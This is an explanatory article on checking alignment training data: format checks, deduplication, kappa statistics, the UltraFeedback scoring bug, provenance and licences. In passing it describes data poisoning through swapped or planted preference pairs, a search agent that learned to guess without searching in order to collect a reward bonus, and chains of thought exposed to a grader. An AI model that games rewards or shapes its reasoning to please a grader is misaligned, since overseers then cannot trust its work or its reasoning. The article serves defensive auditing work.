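# Checking alignment training data: what machines can verify and what needs human judgment

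## What alignment training data contain and what it means to check them

Alignment training data are the examples developers use to shape a language model's behaviour after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, refuse to help with a burglary or express uncertainty. To teach these behaviours, developers train the model further on much smaller collections of answers worth imitating, comparisons between answers, scores, and tasks that a program can grade.

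Alignment datasets used to be small enough for a team to know well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and used some 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with ranked answers. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), from Amazon, describes an eight-stage training pipeline whose first stage alone uses 9.01 million examples, all from public datasets and with no new human annotation. At a minute per example, one person working full time would need about 75 years to read them. Anyone deciding whether such a dataset is fit to train on will therefore leave most of the reading to software and other language models, and needs to know which of their judgments to trust.

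### Five kinds of example

| Kind | Invented example | What a checker has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A request to make "send me the file" polite, with the answer "Could you send me the file, please?" | The answer |
| Preference pair | The question why the sky is blue, with two answers. The "chosen" one explains that air scatters blue light more than red; the "rejected" one credits reflection from the sea | The choice between the answers |
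| Rating | An explanation of compound interest, with a score of 4 out of 5 for clarity | The score |
| Rubric | For a summary of a lease: gives the monthly rent (weight 3), gives the notice period (weight 2), stays under 100 words (weight 1) | The items and their weights |
| Task with an automatic grader | "What is 17 × 24?", with a program that looks for 408 | The task and the program |

The label "chosen" often means only that an answer was preferred to the alternative shown, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback; both answers may be wrong. Some datasets also record how strong the preference was. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

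Rubrics are the most recent of the five to be used as training data. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, split into independent units that a grader can verify one at a time. Different units can have different graders. In Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, Python functions check the criteria that code can verify, such as paragraph length. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade, decides whether a reply avoids shellfish dishes for a user who mentioned an allergy earlier.

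### How the examples reach the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations. The training program presents the prompt and adjusts the model so that each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the recorded answer becomes more probable. The model learns to imitate the answer, including any mistakes in it.

Developers can train a language model on preference pairs in two ways. The older method first trains a reward model, a second model that gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). This step usually assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the labels well. Reinforcement learning then updates the language model. The language model generates responses,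 the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to train without a separate reward model. DPO scores each response by β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more probable the model in training makes the response than a frozen reference copy does; β sets how strongly the method holds the model to that copy. It fits these scores to the chosen and rejected labels with the same formula as before. The update gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. This is sensible when the labels are right, but if a pair's labels are swapped, a model that has learned the general pattern will disagree with them, and the error will cause a large update in the wrong direction.

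Developers often turn ratings into preference pairs, for instance by pairing the best-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Rubrics and automatic graders supply rewards for reinforcement learning directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 rubric items for each prompt. In one version of their method, the reward was the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. A lease summary that gives the rent and keeps to the length but omits the notice period would earn (3 + 1) / 6, or 0.67. A task with a known answer is then a rubric with one item.

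Anyone checking a dataset first needs to know what the training will use. For their last stage, Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset from Anthropic. They ignored its responses and labels during training and used an existing reward model to score their own model's responses. They would have learned nothing about the rewards in that stage by auditing the HH-RLHF labels.

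### Six questions about one pair

A preference pair might have the prompt "My grandmother is 84, has a cold, and wants me to ask her doctor for antibiotics. Should I?" The chosen answer is that viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses, so the user should tell her this and not ask the doctor. The rejected answer is that she is old enough to know what she wants, so the user should ask and let the doctor decide.

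One check is whether the file is well formed, meaning that each record has a prompt and two non-empty answers in the fields the training code reads. Records often fail this check. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) dropped records with missing or invalid messages from Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public set of demonstrations, which reduced it from 2,152,112 examples to 1,944,341, or by nearly 10%.

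Provenance is the record of who or what produced an example and what has happened to it since. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a nurse, a hurried contractor or another language model wrote the chosen answer. Chang and colleagues can list the models that wrote many of their demonstrations, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen, although the researchers generated none of those answers themselves.

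One check is whether the chosen answer is correct. In this example the medical claim is true, and a reference work can confirm it. Real pairs can be much worse. *RE-PO* (2025) reproduces one whose prompt asks for only a single number from 1 to 14. The chosen answer starts with the right number, but then adds a series of problems that were not in the prompt and gets many of them wrong, for example by classifying buildings as companies.

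Another check is whether the same rater would make the same choice again. Both answers to the grandmother question are defensible, and a tired rater might choose the other one next week. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement between different raters instead, and found that their trained labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Disagreement between raters can reflect carelessness or an honest difference of opinion, and asking the same person the same question twice helps to separate the two.

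The fact about viruses does not settle which answer is better, because the choice also depends on values. One person may think the user owes the grandmother the plain truth, while another may think an 84-year-old's request should reach her doctor. A label is value-laden when informed people can disagree about it in this way without either side making a factual error. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

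Another question is whether someone has tampered with the pair. An attacker could have swapped its labels or planted it among hundreds like it. Such deliberate alteration, meant to produce a behaviour the developer did not intend, is called data poisoning. For example, advice not to bother the doctor is reasonable for a cold, but if it appeared in enough pairs about enough illnesses, it might teach a model to discourage sick people from seeing doctors, even though no single pair would look wrong.

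### What decides who can check a property

Whether code, an LLM judge or a person can settle one of these six properties depends on three further questions.

Some training data can be checked against a reference answer that does not depend on the checker's opinion. Of the mathematics, science and puzzle prompts in Rufus-Air, 83.5% ask for a final answer that a program compares with a short stored one. In the grandmother pair, the medical claim has a reference but the preference does not. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, compares the methods by training models on the cleaned data and testing those models. Without a ground truth for the labels, it cannot measure how many bad labels a method caught or how many good ones it discarded.

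Does the property show in one example, or only across many, or only in the trained model? A per-example check finds an empty answer. Finding a duplicate takes a dataset-level check, one that compares examples or computes statistics over all of them. Some properties escape both. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the open model OLMo-3-7B agrees sycophantically with users more than doubled after its DPO stage, and traces such transfer to data that are neutral on the subject. Someone reading those pairs for flattery would have had little to flag. (Other hidden traits are stranger still, and pass through data with no visible connection to them.)

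Checks differ in how easily someone who wants to pass them can fake a pass, whether that is a vendor, an annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers, an attacker, or the model in training. Chang and colleagues initially gave their search agent a small bonus for putting its final answer in the required format. The model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so they removed the bonus. Their later rule withholds any positive reward unless at least two tool calls succeed. This confirms that the searches ran but not that the answer depended on them, so the team also audits transcripts. They order the training stages largely by how easily a model could game the reward, and use the learned reward model last.

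A machine check can fail for different reasons, which are easy to confuse. If the machine is not accurate enough, a better machine will fix the problem. If the label is value-laden, greater accuracy will not help, because the decision belongs to people who have the authority to make it. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) follows this distinction for data meant to express a particular set of values. It describes using a language model's ratings to screen for clarity and completeness, and explicitly not to measure fit with the values. If nobody can see the property by reading the data, human review does not help either.

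### Scoring the checker

A checker can miss bad examples and flag good ones, so describing its accuracy takes at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of bad examples that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good examples that it flags. Anyone who has to read the flagged examples will care most about a third number, precision, which is the share of flagged examples that are bad.

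Precision depends on the share of bad pairs in the dataset as well as on the checker. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs are bad, and a checker has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 180 bad pairs and 490 good ones, a precision of 27%. If 2,000 pairs were bad, the same checker would flag 1,800 bad pairs and 400 good ones, a precision of 82%.

All three numbers require someone to know which examples are bad. Where nobody does, researchers fall back on agreement between two raters, and raw agreement flatters, because two people flipping coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

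kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Say a person and an LLM judge each mark the same 100 pairs as fit or unfit for training:

| | Judge: fit | Judge: unfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: fit | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Person: unfit | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater says "fit" half the time. If they rated independently at those rates, they would be expected to both say "fit" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both say "unfit" on another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

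Now suppose nearly all the pairs are fit. The two raters both say "fit" on 89 pairs and both say "unfit" on one. They disagree on the other ten, with each rater saying "fit" on five. Observed agreement is still 0.90, but each rater says "fit" 94% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or about 0.89, and kappa falls to 0.11. A judge that passed every pair without reading it would have higher raw agreement with either rater, at 94%, but a kappa of zero.

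Real raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinarians who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. Almost all the verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the table but kept the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found that three evaluators classifying clinical trials had 84% agreement but a kappa of 0.04.

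Zec and colleagues regard the low kappa as a distortion and recommend another statistic, AC1, which stays high in such cases. Kowalska and colleagues keep kappa but also report agreement for each verdict, which was 94% for "yes" and only 22% for "no". Their approach seems clearly better for checking training data, because the checker exists to deliver the rare verdict, and AC1 would give the judge that passes everything a score of about 0.94.

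A published kappa should be reported with its label distribution and an account of which examples were included. In a sample from *PairPref*, a test set by Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), every item pairs a situation where a user's stated preference should apply with one where it should not. Chance agreement is therefore about one half, and 99.25% raw agreement between two annotators gives a kappa of 0.985. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, using a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three annotations per sample that agreed best and dropping the samples where even those three were far apart.

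## Format, duplicates and processing errors: what ordinary code can settle

Code can detect some faults without a second rater or a kappa score. For example, a short program can check whether a record has a "chosen" field, and it will return the same result every time. Teams run such checks first because they cost almost nothing and spare LLM judges and paid experts from reviewing records that the training code cannot read. Even some of these simple checks are less certain, usually because somebody has to choose a threshold.

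### Records, turns and templates

A schema check tests whether each record is well formed and whether every value has the right type and falls within the allowed range. It catches a score stored as the text "4" where the training code expects a number, or a rating of 11 on a ten-point scale. It misses a rating of 10 that should have been a 1, because both numbers are in range.

Code can also enforce the order of messages in a conversation. User and model normally take turns, any standing instructions from the developer come at the start, and the model speaks last because the model is trained on its replies. Someone still has to decide how strict to be. Real users do send two messages in a row, and rejecting those records removes a pattern the model will encounter in use.

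Before training, a chat template joins the turns into one string, with special markers where each turn begins and ends, and a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens. Mistakes at this step don't change the dataset file, so every record can be valid while the model trains on the wrong text. According to *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Ai2 formatted the demonstrations for its 7-billion-parameter "thinking" model with a template that included the model's identity in the prompt. After a "minor miscommunication" between teams, the later DPO and reinforcement learning stages used a slightly different template. By the time Ai2 had learned to keep the identity out of the template, it did not have the resources to retrain that model.

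Another bug affected the marker that opens a thinking model's reasoning. Training code masks parts of a conversation the model should not learn to produce, such as the user's words. Ai2's code also masked the reasoning marker when the template contained it, so the model would not have learned to start reasoning. For later models, the team worked around the bug by preparing the data with a template that lacks the marker. Ai2's *OLMo 2 Preview Post-trained Models* reports that the preview models' tokenizer split text differently from the standard fast version, a mismatch that has since been resolved.

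Ai2 now has a script that compares two tokenizers and lists the differences, but someone still has to know which differences are intended. Another useful test is to pass a few records through the real training pipeline, turn the tokens back into text, and confirm that every token of the model's reply counts towards training and none of the user's tokens do.

### Empty, cut-off and tied answers

Code finds every empty answer, but it can identify a truncated one with certainty only if the record includes the reason generation stopped. The software that runs a model can usually report whether the output hit a length limit. Without that information, a checker has to guess from signs such as an unclosed bracket or a missing full stop, and many complete answers have no full stop because they end in a web address or a line of verse. The training program may also cut long records to fit its own length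 limit, which can make two answers identical if they differ only at the end.

A model trained with DPO learns nothing from a pair whose chosen and rejected answers are identical. The two answers always get the same score, and the update that would make the text more probable cancels the one that would make it less probable. The pair wastes some computing time but does no other harm, though a few thousand such pairs suggest an error earlier in the data pipeline.

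Nearly tied pairs cause more trouble. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a large public dataset of answers from 17 language models, with scores and written critiques by GPT-4. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open preference datasets, notes that GPT-4 frequently gave the chosen and rejected answers the same score. Code can find every tie, but it cannot determine whether a gap of half a point is large enough to trust. The study also scored the pairs with a separate reward model, which agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's orderings. A disagreement is a reason to look at the pair, but it does not show whether the ordering or the reward model is wrong, particularly as UltraFeedback's own reward model reached only 66–71% accuracy.

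### Duplicates

To find exact duplicates, a program computes a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that is identical for identical texts and practically never matches for different ones. Someone still has to choose what to hash. Ignoring spaces and capitals is harmless in most prose but not in Python, where indentation changes what a program does. Hashing only the prompts would flag legitimate records, because one prompt with several ranked answers yields several pairs. If the same pair appears twice with opposite labels, code can prove the contradiction but cannot determine which label to keep, and two honest raters may have disagreed.

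Near duplicates are harder to find because there are so many pairs to compare, about 40 trillion for the 9.01 million examples in the first stage of Rufus-Air. MinHash, the standard shortcut, breaks each text into overlapping runs of words. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function gives every run a pseudo-random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches across 100 different hash functions gives a fair estimate of it from 100 numbers per text.

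To avoid comparing all pairs, the program can cut each list of 100 numbers into 20 bands of five and compare only texts that agree on a whole band. Two texts with similarity s then become candidates with probability

1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

which is about 5% at s = 0.3, 47% at s = 0.5 and over 99.9% at s = 0.8. Whoever picks the number and size of the bands picks the threshold.

In the earlier question about the grandmother, changing her age from 84 to 79 leaves 13 of the 16 three-word runs intact, which gives a similarity of 13/19, or 0.68. Changing "cold" to "UTI" (urinary tract infection) gives the same similarity. The new age doesn't affect the advice, but the new illness reverses it, because bacteria cause most UTIs and doctors treat them with antibiotics. No threshold on this measure can remove the redundant age variant while keeping the illness variant, which is a valuable contrast.

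Embedding similarity uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It finds paraphrases that share few words, which MinHash misses. It may still place the question about the cold close to the one about the infection, since both involve an old woman, a doctor and antibiotics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists deduplication among the cleaning methods used throughout training but gives no thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell what the process removed.

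### Test questions and personal data

Training on a benchmark's questions can inflate a model's score on that benchmark, so developers search their data for test questions, typically by looking for runs of words that appear in both. A full match is hard to dispute, but developers have to judge how long a run to require. Short runs produce false matches on common phrases. A search for thirteen-word runs will always miss "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", which has nine words. That question comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and many of its questions are about as short.

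The UltraFeedback dataset contained TruthfulQA prompts. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a post on a public leaderboard's forum, natolambert warned that the overlap probably gave an unrealistic boost to models trained on the dataset, including Zephyr-7b-beta and a model Ai2 was then developing. A reply asked for a list of affected models, and the thread later closed for inactivity. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo asked the developers of another model whether it was also affected, and pointed them to cleaned versions of the data from Ai2 and the data-labelling company Argilla. Cleaning the dataset doesn't fix models already trained on it, so each developer has to check which version they used.

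Code can search for personal data in recognizable formats, such as email addresses, phone numbers and payment-card numbers. Card numbers include a check digit, which lets a program reject nine in ten random strings of digits. A match does not establish that the data belongs to a real person, since an email address in a demonstration may be invented. Pattern searches also miss descriptions that could identify someone, such as "the only dentist in the village, who is back in rehab".

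### UltraFeedback's perfect tens

In late 2023 Argilla was preparing to train Notus, a small chat model, on UltraFeedback. According to dvilasuero's model card, the team sorted the examples by the score of the chosen answer, highest first, and noticed that many of the top answers were poor. They then displayed GPT-4's critiques alongside the scores and found highly negative comments beside very high scores, usually a perfect 10. They identified hundreds of such examples, reported the bug, and told the Hugging Face team that had trained Zephyr on the same scores. Argilla soon narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

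The cause was an error in processing the scores. dvsrepo (2023) explains in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that answers with the lowest scores, 1 or less, ended up with high ones such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. A script would produce these numbers if it mistook a score such as 0.8 for a fraction and multiplied it by ten. This explanation is an inference, but it fits dvsrepo's suggested fix of dividing the affected scores by ten.

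Every faulty record would have passed a schema check, because the score was a number between 1 and 10, the critique was fluent English, and the chosen answer had the highest score. Only comparing the score with the critique could expose the error, and nobody had thought to do that until people read the two side by side.

After that, code could take over. A collaborator called plaguss ran the critiques of the top-scoring answers through a small sentiment model, which rated each from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The test then fits on one line:

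`suspects = data[(data.overall_score >= 10) & (data.sentiment < 0.3)]`

The rule returned about 1,800 records, and plaguss judged that most of them needed correcting. It worked badly on answers scoring from 8 to just under 10, where even those with a sentiment below 0.001 seemed "mostly ok". GPT-4 could write a harsh critique of a decent answer, so the rule was good at finding this bug but not at finding bad answers in general.

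The sentiment model made mistakes too. It rated one critique 0.99, close to the most positive rating possible, even though the critique said the model "provided no output" and should follow the instruction more closely. The critique ended with some kind words about honesty. The answer had a score of 10.

A single summary statistic could easily have hidden the fault. Across the 62,670 records with scores of roughly 5 and up, plaguss found a correlation of 0.35 between score and critique sentiment, which looks like ordinary noisy data. But among the 9,964 records with scores of about 9 and up, the correlation was −0.60, so higher scores went with more negative critiques.

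Training metrics might not have revealed the errors either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped known shares of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of labels swapped, the models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also found that swapping 30% of the pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal when those pairs were the closest calls, but left it largely intact when they were the clearest cases. UltraFeedback's faulty pairs, in which a useless answer beat a decent one, look more like the clear cases.

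For Notus, Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of GPT-4's ratings for separate qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. How to weigh those qualities is itself a value choice, as *Helpful or Safe?* argues of the dataset's binary labels. Averaging changed the chosen answer in about half of all cases, and Notus beat Zephyr-7B-beta on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Most of the changes must come from using a different measure, because the scoring bug affected only two thousand examples, about 3% of the dataset. Wu therefore seems mistaken in attributing the changes to the bug. The benchmark result also doesn't show how much harm the bug had done. dvilasuero left open whether the corrected overall scores would work better than the averaged ratings.

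### Making the test permanent

A fault found once can return in the next version of the data, or in another dataset that passes through the same script. It makes sense to keep the test that caught it, run it on every new version and block training when it fails. Known bad records also belong in the test suite, including the critique that the sentiment model misclassified. That record shows the need for a second, simpler rule that an answer with no output may never receive a high score.

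Other tests of this kind compare labels across sources. A program can count how often each model's answers are labelled "chosen" and compare the counts with those from the dataset's previous version. In UltraFeedback, a bug that turned the lowest scores into the highest should have given the weakest of the 17 models a suspicious number of "chosen" answers. This test works only if the records show which model wrote each answer.

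OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how counting by source also helped explain why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The company then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher.

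By then the habit had spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the demonstrations used to train GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. People had to decide which words the filter should include. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

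The length difference between chosen and rejected answers is even easier to monitor. Wu found that reward models relied more on length as their labels got worse. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, when the labels carried no information. A sudden jump in the length difference from one version of a dataset to the next is worth investigating, but a fixed limit would be hard to justify because longer answers are often longer for good reason.

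The inputs to a grader during reinforcement learning need the same checks. Developers want to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as evidence of what it is doing. If the grader receives that text and rewards it, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic, through a technical error, exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought.

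If 8% of a grader's inputs contain text that should not be there, a random sample of 100 inputs has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of the faulty ones. A person reading the sample could then spot the error if they knew what did not belong. Once the rule is explicit, a program can search every input for the marker that opens the reasoning and stop the run at the first match.

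## Provenance: where an example came from and who or what wrote it

A record can pass every format check and still come with false information about its origin. For the pair about the grandmother's cold, a supplier might tell a developer that a nurse with the account name A-17 wrote the chosen answer, that another annotator preferred it in March, and that the developer may use the pair to train a commercial model. The developer needs separate evidence for each claim.

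| Claim | Usual evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file has not changed since March | A cryptographic hash that an outsider has held since March | Anything that was already wrong in March |
| The supplier released it | A digital signature | A thief had the key, or the supplier signed without looking |
| The licence permits the use | The licence text and the terms of every source | The licensor never owned the text |
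| A person, or a particular model, wrote the text | Generation logs, keystrokes, detectors, watermarks | The writer pasted or retyped it from elsewhere |
| A particular annotator gave the label | Login records and identity checks | Somebody else was using the account |

Code can determine whether a file has changed and whose key signed it, but it can determine less about licences and much less about who or what wrote the text.

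### A signed chain for one preference pair

Any good hash function can find duplicates, but checking provenance requires a cryptographic one, such as SHA-256, because nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. To sign a file, the supplier combines its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

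The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies recommend both techniques. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) explicitly includes data for alignment and for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and asks whoever revises the data to sign the revision. For the grandmother pair, such a chain could work like this:

1. An annotator picks an answer. The annotation tool saves the prompt, both answers, the label, the account names and the time as one record, and computes its hash.
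2. The supplier joins the day's hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. It signs that hash and sends it to a log that an outsider keeps and nobody can edit, which fixes the date. If the day produced 33,000 records, the supplier can later prove that any one of them was among them by producing at most 16 other hashes.
3. The developer recomputes the hashes on delivery and checks the signature.
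4. A reviewer notices that the labels are swapped and corrects them. The corrected record gets a new hash and the reviewer's signature, and the old record stays in the log.
5. The training program compares the dataset's hash with the approved one, refuses to start if they differ, and writes the hash into the log of the run.

A signed manifest can then connect the data to the finished model. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for content provenance, lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients of a fine-tuned model. Dataset files usually have no room for a manifest, so it goes in a separate file. One of C2PA's sample manifests uses SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers have built different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest supplier could show an auditor one file and deliver another.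 Buyers should therefore refuse manifests that use SHA-1.

Signing tools covered models before datasets. When Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of an open-source library for signing models, it described datasets as a future extension. *Sentry* (2025) applies the same kind of signed statement to both models and datasets. However, a log entry does not prove that the training run used the approved file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes to prove this cryptographically, by showing which batches of data went into which updates.

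Hashes and signatures cannot detect problems that arose before the tool computed the first hash. If A-17 pasted in a chatbot's answer, or a cousin was using the account, every later hash will still match and every signature will verify. The NSA guidance quotes a warning that consumers cannot determine from provenance metadata alone whether content is "true". *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise accepts signed statements as evidence of how software was built, but not automatically as proof that a human authorised it or that it is safe. If UltraFeedback had been signed on release, the signature would have helped detect later changes to the dataset, but it would not have revealed which of the perfect-ten scores were mistaken.

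### Licences and sources

A program can quickly read the licence tag on a dataset's web page, but researchers who compared such tags with the creators' own documents found that the tags were often missing or wrong.

The first large comparison, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,858 alignment datasets from 44 collections, including HH-RLHF. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, showed no licence for 69% of them, and the code-sharing site GitHub showed none for 72%. The team searched papers and repositories by hand and reduced the share without a licence to 31%. It also found 432 datasets whose terms allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these (28%) as open to commercial use and 217 with no licence. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. The count of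 restricted datasets depends on a legal judgment, since the team treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. It is disputed whether those terms bind someone who only downloads the outputs.

In a follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) checked the terms of the original sources as well as the datasets' licences. Among 3,717 text datasets, mostly for post-training, only 25% had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the tokens came from datasets with a restriction on at least one source. For 79% of the tokens, the dataset's licence was permissive or missing while a source was restricted. These percentages show that reading only a dataset's own licence can miss restrictions on its sources, but they are a poor guide to how likely that is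 for a small preference dataset, because counting by tokens gives the few largest datasets most of the weight.

More recent audits have automated part of the work. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) ran a licence scanner over 1,015 datasets tagged with common permissive licences. These licences require anyone passing on the material to include the licence text and copyright notice, but 96.5% of the datasets lacked the text and only 2.3% had both. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, while every type of restrictive term did so less than 7% of the time.

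These chains include image datasets and cover only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that name their training data. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had an unlicensed dataset in its chain. Even a small legal team could therefore settle a large share of the uncertainty by spending a few weeks writing to those datasets' creators.

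How a developer obtained its data can matter as much as how it used them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues cite a case where a US court held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

Language models can help trace sources. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents read the papers, web pages and repositories behind 83 popular post-training datasets and record each source with supporting evidence. The agents traced 430 datasets joined by 971 links. The system discarded any supposed source newer than the dataset built from it, and sent doubtful links to human experts. The tracing found problems that would be hard to see in one dataset alone. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the examples were redundant because the collection had included the same source by several routes.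 Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark, although its makers had never added that benchmark themselves. Agents that work from documentation will miss any source that nobody wrote down.

### Whether a person did the work

A developer who pays for human judgments may receive ones generated by a language model. In an early study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to write summaries.

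Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found far more suspected AI use on MTurk than on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. In July and August 2025, they gave the same five-minute survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. They suspected anyone who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open answer, or admitted to using AI. At least one of these applied to 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the MTurk group.

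Nobody knows which of these participants really used AI, and some who "admitted" it may have been clicking at random. The 8% is only four people. When the researchers asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they suspected nobody of using it, but a drop from four to none could easily be chance. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of participants then gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. A survey also differs from annotation work, which may pay better and last for months.

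Attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option, no longer offer much protection against AI agents. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that completes surveys by itself. According to CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, the agent kept up a consistent persona and passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), an annotation study of posts about well-being, put three checks in every bundle of 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two. An agent that failed each check independently 0.2% of the time would fail two or more in about one bundle in 80,000. The researchers also banned AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who copied text. They acknowledge that no protocol can rule AI out.

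Westwood's result concerns what an agent can do, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how many annotators use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and conflate distinct risks. Xu and Malkin found no browser agents among their participants, but the agents were not yet widely available. When they tested several, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. A question asking whether the respondent is an AI is easy to add and will catch the agents whose operators haven't told them to lie.

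An older problem is that the person giving a label may not be the annotator named in the record. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker identification numbers. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English. Labels attributed to "A-17, registered nurse" may therefore come from someone who bought the account.

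### Detectors and watermarks

AI-text detectors are designed to recognise a model's style. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, in the company's own tests, caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew the tool six months later because of its low accuracy. At those rates, if 8% of answers were AI-written, the share suspected on Prolific, about 20% of the answers it flagged would be AI-written. At the MTurk share, 94% would be.

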